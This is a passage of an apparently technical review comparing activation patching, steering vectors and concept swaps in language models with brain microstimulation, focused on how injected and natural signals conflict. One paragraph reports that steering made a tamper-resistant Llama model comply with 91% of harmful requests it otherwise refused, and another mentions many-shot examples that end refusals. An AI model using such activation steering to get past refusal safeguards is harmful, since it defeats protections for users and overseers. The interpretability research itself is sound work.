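The one-layer patch may also have been applied at too early a layer to be a fair test. The attention heads that supplied Qwen's function vector are in layers 16 to 18, but the patch was at layer 7. In Llama, the head is in layer 13 and the patch was at layer 8. The final token had probably received little information about the task by the patched layer, which would explain both the small natural change and the patch's failure. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent the task at another layer or position. Patching just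 after those heads would show whether a single natural activation can set the task once the final token has received that information.

The comparisons at equal length show that a vector may not do what its name suggests. Llama responded only to the vector for the right task. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, so Qwen's success was not good evidence that it had received the specific instruction "use the past tense".

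Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turns the edit into a lasting change of task. They added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already written the task elsewhere, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases across the two models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layer 22 or beyond in Qwen and layer 18 or beyond in Llama. The register edit has no matching subtraction test, so this result doesn't directly compare the two methods.

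They also gave the correct answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If the vector had set the task of giving the correct answer, its effect should have switched labels too. Instead, the part of the effect that depended on the assignment was slightly in the wrong direction, and another part favored the same literal label under both assignments. The effect looks much more like a push toward particular outputs than a change to a task that later layers carry out.

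In the main comparison, Shih and colleagues tested each model on one task and at one layer, chosen because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering vectors behave this way. Each model also had a different task, so Llama's greater selectivity could be due to the translation task rather than the model.

### When several natural signals disagree

Patching in an activation from another prompt avoids edits 77 times the natural size, but it can create a conflict between signals that agreed in their original context. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used prompts that list who loves what. In the prompt receiving the patch, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

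They took the activation at the source prompt's final token, just before the model looks up the answer, and patched it into the first prompt. In the source run, every signal in this activation led to "pie". In the new context, each leads to a different word:

| What the model uses | Answer in the new context |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
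| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| The original question, if the patch has no effect | tea |

The answer therefore shows which signal the model followed. With 20 groups of words in the prompt, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the name and the pointer had more influence. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

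Some answers matched none of the three signals. These answers clustered around the patched position and became rarer with distance from it, which suggests that the position signal is imprecise. They give little support to the idea that the model averages positions, because averaging should produce answers between the positions that the signals favoured.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues could predict the probabilities quite well by adding the signals' contributions to each word's score. For the word in group $i$, the score is

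$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a Gaussian centred on the patched position $i_P$. The second adds a fixed amount to the word that goes with the name, in group $i_L$, and the third adds a fixed amount to the word the pointer points to, in group $i_R$. The width of the Gaussian and the weights of the last two terms can vary along the list.

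When a model adds the scores from two signals, its answer can be much less certain if the signals conflict than if they agree. Suppose there are 20 words, each with a starting score of 0. Position adds 4 to one word's score and 3.5 to each of its neighbours, while the name adds 4 to a word elsewhere in the list. After the softmax, the positional word and the name's word each have a probability of about 29%, and the two neighbours together have 35%. If the name instead favours the same word as position, as it would in an ordinary prompt, that word's score is 8 and its probability is 97%. A conflict can therefore produce errors and divided answers that rarely appear in normal use, even if the model combines the signals in the same way.

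The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the measured probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone, with no spread, had a similarity of 0.44, worse than giving every word the same probability. But the measured probabilities were averages over 150 patches for each combination of positions, so the fit can't show that the signals add on every run. The scores also showed some interaction. The name contributed more when it favoured a word close to the patched position, and less when it favoured one close to the pointer's word.

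Another way to tell whether an activation holds an answer or a pointer that later layers use to find it is to patch in an answer that the receiving prompt doesn't contain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the prompt that received the patch. Patching at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation seems to contain a pointer that needs a matching word in the context, and by the next layer the model has retrieved the answer.

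A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, preferred the prompt's answer to the true one in 96% of cases. The scores of both answers still rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, so the true answer was still present in the model when it lost.

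Two attention heads contributed most of the support for the true answer, by lowering the score of its rival. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the word "Google" (or its equivalent in other prompts) by five, the true answer outscored its rival in 50% of cases instead of 4%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they depended heavily on the prompt. When they rephrased the second sentence as a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 chose the true answer about half the time without any edit. Much of the advantage of the answer stated in the prompt apparently came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way.

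In their counts for the question format, boosting the two heads reduced the number of answers copied from the prompt from 2,171 to 175, but increased true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. About 70% of the lost copies were replaced by a word that was neither answer, so the edit mostly suppressed one answer without restoring the other. If an experimenter counted only the two expected answers, the true one would make up 94% of them. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find a small set of heads with comparable control, and similar edits raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

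### Swapping one concept for another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic change a concept that the model is using but hasn't written, while keeping the natural scale. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say the word later.

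To swap two concepts, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the amounts:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $c$ holds the two amounts, $\sigma$ exchanges them, and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which allows for directions that aren't at right angles. If an activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the edited activation contains 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". The rest of the activation doesn't change.

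When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer". After they replaced soccer with rugby in the model's activations, it answered "Rugby". This swap could have edited the answer directly. In a better test, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model normally answers 8, but replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Neither animal appears in the question or the answer, so later layers seem to have computed the number of legs from the replacement animal.

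The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would be pushing the model directly toward a new answer. To check for this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is consistent with the model using the concept to compute the answer. On 50 two-step questions like this one, a swap produced the intended new answer on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

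They also kept the edit the same and changed the question, as in the move-swap control. Swapping France for China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present. This makes sense because a weaker original signal produces a weaker injected one.

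Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, infers that the questions about France all draw on one shared representation, because the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question. The experiment is good evidence for a shared format but weaker evidence for a single copy. The researchers made the swap at every token and over a range of layers, so it would have changed every copy of "France" in the same format.

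Swapping also works for concepts longer than one word. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) built directions for phrases such as "black hole" in five open models. Swapping these phrases moved answers towards ones that fit the replacement.

The most useful result for interpreting conflicts comes from a swap that changed some responses but not others. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

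The swap left plenty of information about Spanish elsewhere in the activations, and continuing the text evidently depends on that information. The naming and continuation tasks probably use different parts of the activation. DeAngelis and Newsome's monkeys may have done something similar when they relied little on some MT sites to judge direction but more on them to judge depth. An experimenter who tested only continuation might mistakenly conclude that the prompt had overridden the edit, and one who tested only naming might conclude the opposite.

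A line-length task gave the same kind of split. After reading a passage, the model reported a line width of 46 characters. A swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the report to 65. The swap also changed the model's answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the count, although it never wrote the number. Even with the swap, the model broke the line at the original width when it continued the passage.

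### Why overwriting doesn't reveal the combination rule

The register edit and the concept swaps are good tests of whether later steps use a value. They are much weaker tests of how a model combines two values, because they remove most of the natural one. If the edit reduces the natural signal to zero, averaging, summation and winner-take-all all predict an output in the direction of the injected signal, and the maximum rule predicts a response equal to the injected signal's. An output that follows the edit therefore doesn't show which rule the model uses.

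Failed edits are no easier to interpret. As with any patch, surviving copies of the original signal may have outweighed the edit, or the edit may have missed what the model uses. Nobody measured how strong such copies were in Shih and colleagues' model, so the 80% agreement can't be used as a weight in an averaging formula.

Anthropic's researchers did run one experiment in which two signals coexisted. In sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit some country, they replaced the country's initial vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

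$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured where the activation at that token lay on the line between its values for the two pure countries. In the early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's value and then jumped to the other's as $\alpha$ crossed a threshold. Even with the most evenly balanced mixtures, the activations for individual sentences tended to end up near one of the two values.

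The same input therefore looks like averaging at one layer and winner-take-all at a later one, much as a small difference between two bumps grows over time in Liu and Wang's ring network. This result is better evidence of competition than any of the swaps, because both signals were present and the researchers varied their relative strength. But both signals entered at the same token, before the first layer, as a mixture that ordinary text never contains. The result may differ when a steering vector opposes a word several tokens away.

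The swapping method could test this if experimenters set the two amounts separately instead of exchanging them. They could leave the original concept at full strength, add the other one in several steps, and record the full distribution of answers. The line-length task suits this test better than countries do, because its answers are ordered, whereas no country is halfway between France and China. If the model holds counts of 46 and 66 equally strongly, averaging predicts an answer near 56, and winner-take-all predicts one or the other. Experimenters would also need to check the edited activation before any later layer acts on it. If the model arranges numbers in order, adding the directions for 46 and 66 might already produce something close to 56, in which case the edit would have caused the averaging, not the later layers.

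## Unnatural activity, compensation and other alternative explanations

An answer that falls between two signals suggests that the system combined them, and an answer that matches one of them suggests that it used only that one. Both inferences assume that the injected signal resembles a natural one, reaches the output by the usual route and does not otherwise affect the system. These assumptions can fail in brains and in language models, and when they do, they can produce results that look like any of the outcomes.

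### Patterns that no stimulus evokes

Imaging of individual neurons shows that even a weak current activates a sparse, scattered set of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode. The current probably excites axons within a few tens of micrometres of the tip, and those axons belong to cells in many places. The scatter may be wider in later visual areas. Cicmil and Krug note that directly connected clusters of neurons are mostly less than 4.5 millimetres apart in V1 but can be more than 10 millimetres apart in those later areas.

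*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes the problem geometrically. The firing rates of $N$ neurons define a point in $N$-dimensional space. During a task, activity normally stays within a much smaller region, called the intrinsic manifold, and most random perturbations move it out of that region. If 1,000 neurons normally vary along only 10 dimensions, a random change has on average 1% of its squared length in those dimensions.

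MT is a favourable case because raising the activity of a whole column resembles the effect of real motion. Activity scattered across other columns would mostly add noise, unless the distant neurons shared the column's preference. That fits the small loss of sensitivity that Fetsch and colleagues measured with weak currents, and perhaps also the impaired motion processing that Groh and colleagues often found with stronger ones.

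A null result is weak evidence when a perturbation pushes activity off the manifold. A monkey might follow the dots and ignore the current because, as Jazayeri and Afraz point out, the area is irrelevant to the task, the current reached too few neurons, or the right neurons fired in a pattern that later areas can't use. In none of these cases did the natural signal outcompete the injected one. Unnatural activity can also have strong effects on perception and behaviour. People report unfamiliar flashes of light when a current stimulates their V1, and strong stimulation there makes animals look towards the corresponding location. If the injected signal prevails, the result might therefore reflect how conspicuous that signal is more than how the brain resolves ordinary conflicts.

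One control is to present both signals visually, as in the experiments with two moving patterns. Another is to record from the stimulated area, which would show how much the activity there differs from any activity the dots produce.

### Steered states that no prompt produces

For language models, there is a mathematical result about unnatural states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations at any layer are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Let $r$ be an activation before steering, $v$ the steering vector and $r'$ the natural activation for some candidate prompt. The two match only if

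$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r' - (r + v)\rVert^2 = 0$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights. The proof assumes a real-analytic model, which roughly means that Taylor series describe how its activations depend on its weights. A function of this kind that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero.

The proof also assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps, and that the numbers have unlimited precision. It covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. An experimenter could design a vector that produces a natural activation at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

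An exact match is a very strict requirement, though. Even a steering vector a billionth of the usual length would produce a state that no prompt matches, yet it would have no noticeable effect. To interpret a conflict, we need to know whether later layers process the steered state like some natural one.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments on three small models give some evidence about this. They searched, one token at a time, for a prompt that would produce a given set of activations. The search recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token for every set of steered activations. When they instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the unsteered answer. So the nearest natural state they found did not behave like the steered one. However, they only searched prompts of the original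 length.

Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests. With enough examples the model stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that examples and steering work by different mechanisms. They may be right, but the total distance between activations is a poor measure of whether the mechanisms differ. Sixty-four examples change much besides refusal, and two activations can be far apart but still match along the few directions that control refusal. A better test would swap only the components along those directions between the two runs. The result also doesn't contradict Bigelow and colleagues' finding that steering and examples add in log-odds, because two influences can add at the output without producing the same internal state.

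Another of their comparisons raises a more serious problem for conflict experiments. One version of Llama 3 8B had been trained to resist tampering with its activations. It complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the experimenters forced its answer to begin with a cooperative word, which made the ordinary version comply 93% of the time. Steering still made the resistant version comply with 91% of them. Evidently an injected signal can change the model's behavior in a conflict where a signal in the text can't, so its success may not show how the model weighs evidence in a prompt.

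### When an unnatural state is harmless

Patching can create unnatural states even when every inserted number comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of natural states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle. Whether this matters depends on how the model uses the state. If the next step multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the result is the same as without $v$, so the divergence doesn't affect claims about anything after that step.

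The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that natural inputs leave silent. The paper builds a small network in which three units read a state $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$:

$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_3 = [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero, and the network answers "A" if any unit is active. The natural A states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. The natural B states are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate nothing. The difference-of-means vector from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state changes the answer to A, but only by activating $u_3$, which no natural state does. Adding it to the second B state also changes the answer to A, but by activating $u_1$, as the first natural A state does. An experimenter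 who saw only the answers couldn't distinguish the two cases.

As a control, the paper suggests moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Here that removes the switch, which the paper takes as confirmation that a hidden pathway caused it. But the nearest mixture is the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which the network doesn't classify as A either, so the control also removes the switch that ran through $u_1$. The paper also recommends a more direct check, which is to list the units that are active after the edit but never on natural inputs.

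Some hidden effects appear only in certain contexts, so the same edit needs testing in many contexts. In the paper's experiment on another small network, patches trained on some classes were tested on others. Accuracy fell as the patches moved activations further from natural states, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

### Compensation by the rest of the system

Disrupting a region can make it seem responsible for a behaviour when the disruption has only disturbed connected regions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Otchy and colleagues (2015), who found that briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupted singing at once, but destroying it caused only temporary deficits. The recovery alone could mean that other regions took over the work or that the region was never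 essential. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which sudden silencing disrupted singing by disturbing the circuits downstream.

An injected current could also disturb the areas that carry the dots' signal towards a decision. The monkey would then follow the dots less, and the injected signal would seem to have outweighed them. Recordings from downstream areas would show whether the natural signal arrived and was outweighed, or failed to arrive.

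Compensation can also erase an injected signal. When researchers silenced a mouse's premotor cortex in one hemisphere, the activity that prepares a movement was displaced but soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Jazayeri and Afraz add that the amount of tissue silenced doesn't by itself explain the difference, and the likely explanation is that each hemisphere can restore the other. If the brain removed an injected signal in the same way, the animal would follow the natural signal, and the injected one would appear to have lost a competition. Injecting into both hemispheres, or varying the delay before the response, would test this.

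The equivalent in language models is self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and replaced their output with output from unrelated text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next word. They defined

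$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head raised the correct word's score.

Part of this needs no active response at all. A long steering vector shrinks the natural signal when the model rescales its activations, and removing a head usually does the reverse, because it makes the activation shorter. If the removal changes the scale that the model divides by from $S$ to $S'$, and the head is in the last layer, the change in the score is

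$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original score is 15, the head added 0.5 and the scale shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

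Uneven repair could look like winner-take-all. Suppose an experimenter removes the heads that carry a prompt's answer and injects a different answer. If later components restore the original answer on half of the prompts, the outputs will split into two groups according to where the repair worked. To test this, the experimenter can freeze the later components at their values from a run without the removal, as Rushing and Nanda did to isolate the effect of rescaling. If the two groups disappear, repair was responsible for them.

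*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies recovery from corrupted text rather than from missing heads. It tests whether recovery depends on particular heads by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend equally to every token so far, then tracking the activations through the layers. In a conflict experiment, the same edit could show which heads restore a natural signal after the experimenter overwrites it.

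### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can open a route that the model doesn't normally use, even though it inserts a value from a real run. The simplest example in the paper has three units. An input $x$ produces the state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network copies its input through the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

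Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched the third unit. This happens because the patch converts variation in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and the correct next word was "Mary". They trained a direction to encode the order of the two names, once in the feed-forward network of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed.

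| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward network. Patching the whole feed-forward activation didn't move the answer towards the other name at all. The direction learned in the feed-forward network controls the output, but the model probably doesn't use it to track the order of the names.

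Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the same control to the third unit of the small network, which is the genuine route, and find that only 20% of its effect survives, so by their result the control would wrongly rule out that route.

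The 20% depends on the length of the patching vector, however. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part and leave the remaining vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction with a vector of length 1, and when the remaining part is rescaled to that length, it has 100% of the effect. The connected part of the misleading direction also has 100% of the effect at that length, because this network has only one output and every direction's connected part points the same way. The small network therefore can't show whether the control works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so the control is more informative there.

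Wu and colleagues also object that patching the learned direction in the feed-forward network changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. The low rate makes the example less striking. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half could matter a lot. This reply is reasonable but doesn't explain why the whole layer had no such effect.

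Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have more effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of patching two parts at right angles add up to the effect of patching both:

$$e(\text{whole}) \approx e(\text{part}) + e(\text{rest})$$

Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. If the approximation holds for GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the rest of the activation contributes about −55%, which nearly cancels the effect of the learned direction.

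They also show that the training goal can create such an excess. In one small Qwen model that read film reviews, a direction trained to make the target answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the goal, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. This held across fourteen models for patches just before the output. A learned direction may therefore override a prompt mainly because training rewarded it for doing so. Patching the whole activation at the same site is a simple control, but it is incomplete because, in the three-unit network, patching the whole state and patching the misleading direction both give 5.

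Electrodes can also activate unintended pathways, for instance by exciting axons that only pass through the target area. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment in which rats judged sounds. General stimulation of auditory cortex made the rats less sensitive, but stimulating only the neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, biased their choices towards the sound frequency that those neurons respond to most strongly. In a conflict experiment, the loss of sensitivity might be mistaken for a weak injected signal, and the bias for a successful one.

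### When the subject notices

A monkey that recognised stimulated trials might adopt a special strategy for them, such as discounting what it saw. Cicmil and Krug think this is unlikely in the MT experiments. Their best evidence is that, as a side effect of the reward, the monkeys leaned towards the null direction over a session, even on trials without current. This compensated for the current's bias and kept the two choices about equally frequent. If the monkeys had recognised the stimulated trials, they could have earned more rewards by leaning that way only on those trials, which would have nearly cancelled the current's effect.

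The other arguments are more circumstantial. Most currents were between 10 and 40 microamperes, which is below what monkeys can detect before special training, and the experimenters usually moved to a new site each day. A current may also be harder to notice when dots are already driving the same neurons. Cicmil and Krug suggest first training monkeys to detect the current, then checking whether it still biases their judgements.

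After monkeys learned to detect weak currents in V1, they needed stronger stimuli to see anything at the corresponding place in the visual field. Practice with visual stimuli reversed this and made the current harder to detect again. In an experiment that combines a current with a visual stimulus, their relative strength may depend on which one the monkey has practised most recently.

Experimenters can ask a language model whether it notices an injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that someone might inject a thought into their activations, then added a vector for a concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an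 injection, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026).

In one of Lindsey's experiments, models had to copy a sentence and also name a concept injected at the same tokens. All of them did substantially better than chance, so the injected concept and the text could both remain available. If the models had only been asked to copy the sentence, the text would have seemed to override the injected concept.

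Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to measure whether a model notices an injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, including whether humans can breathe underwater, so experiments need control questions whose answer is obviously "no". Asking which concept the experimenter injected is a better test, but the evidence from it is mixed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reviews work in which models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection ended before the question and left no trace in the text, but the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still carried information about which of nine concepts had been injected.

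Conflict between the injected and natural signals may itself help a model detect the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a proposal by Lederman and Mahowald that a steered model detects something odd because its input looks unlikely given the injected concept. If so, models will detect steering most often when the two signals disagree, which is when an experimenter wants the intervention to go undetected.

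Noticing an injection doesn't seem to help models resist it, at least when the ability comes from training. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested seven open models that initially detected at most about 8% of injections. After fine-tuning, the best model detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71% of the time. But steering towards a wrong answer also worked more often after fine-tuning in all five models tested on factual questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Anyone who counts incoherent answers as failed steering could wrongly conclude that the prompt overrode the injection.

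Rivera and Africa also tested Gemma on text that suggested a different concept from the injected one. Gemma named the injected concept 70% of the time and never named a wrong one, so the text apparently made the injected signal harder to identify without replacing it. The detector missed nearly all vectors whose directions were unlike those in its training, so a model that reports nothing may still have received a strong signal.

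To test whether an outcome occurs because the model notices the injection, an experimenter could compare conflicts that the model reports with conflicts that it doesn't, at the same strength. It would be best to ask about the injection in separate runs, because the question itself might change how the model responds to the signal.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a result that survives these controls may show that a site matters without showing what it does. Jazayeri and Afraz recall an old riddle: if removing a transistor makes a radio noisy, is the transistor's function to reduce noise? They also stress that a causal conclusion applies to whatever the experimenter randomised, which in the MT experiments was the current. Concluding that MT's activity changed the monkey's choice also requires assuming that the current didn't work through some other route.

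Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). The same effect may fit several roles. They recommend first stating the proposed operation, then working out where and when its effects should appear and which later quantities should change or stay the same.

Makelov and colleagues proposed that a signal in the residual stream controls which of the two names certain later heads attend to. If so, patching along a direction derived only from those heads' attention should change the model's answer, and it did, scoring 112%. A direction trained on the answers scored 141%, but the lower score is better evidence about the signal's role because nobody had optimised the attention-derived direction to change the answer.

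Anyone who claims that a brain area averages two signals should make the same kind of predictions. In Liu and Wang's simulations, LIP merges the two signals into a single bump of activity. If this also happens in the brain, recordings from LIP should show the bump before the monkey responds, and a stronger current should move it towards the stimulated direction.
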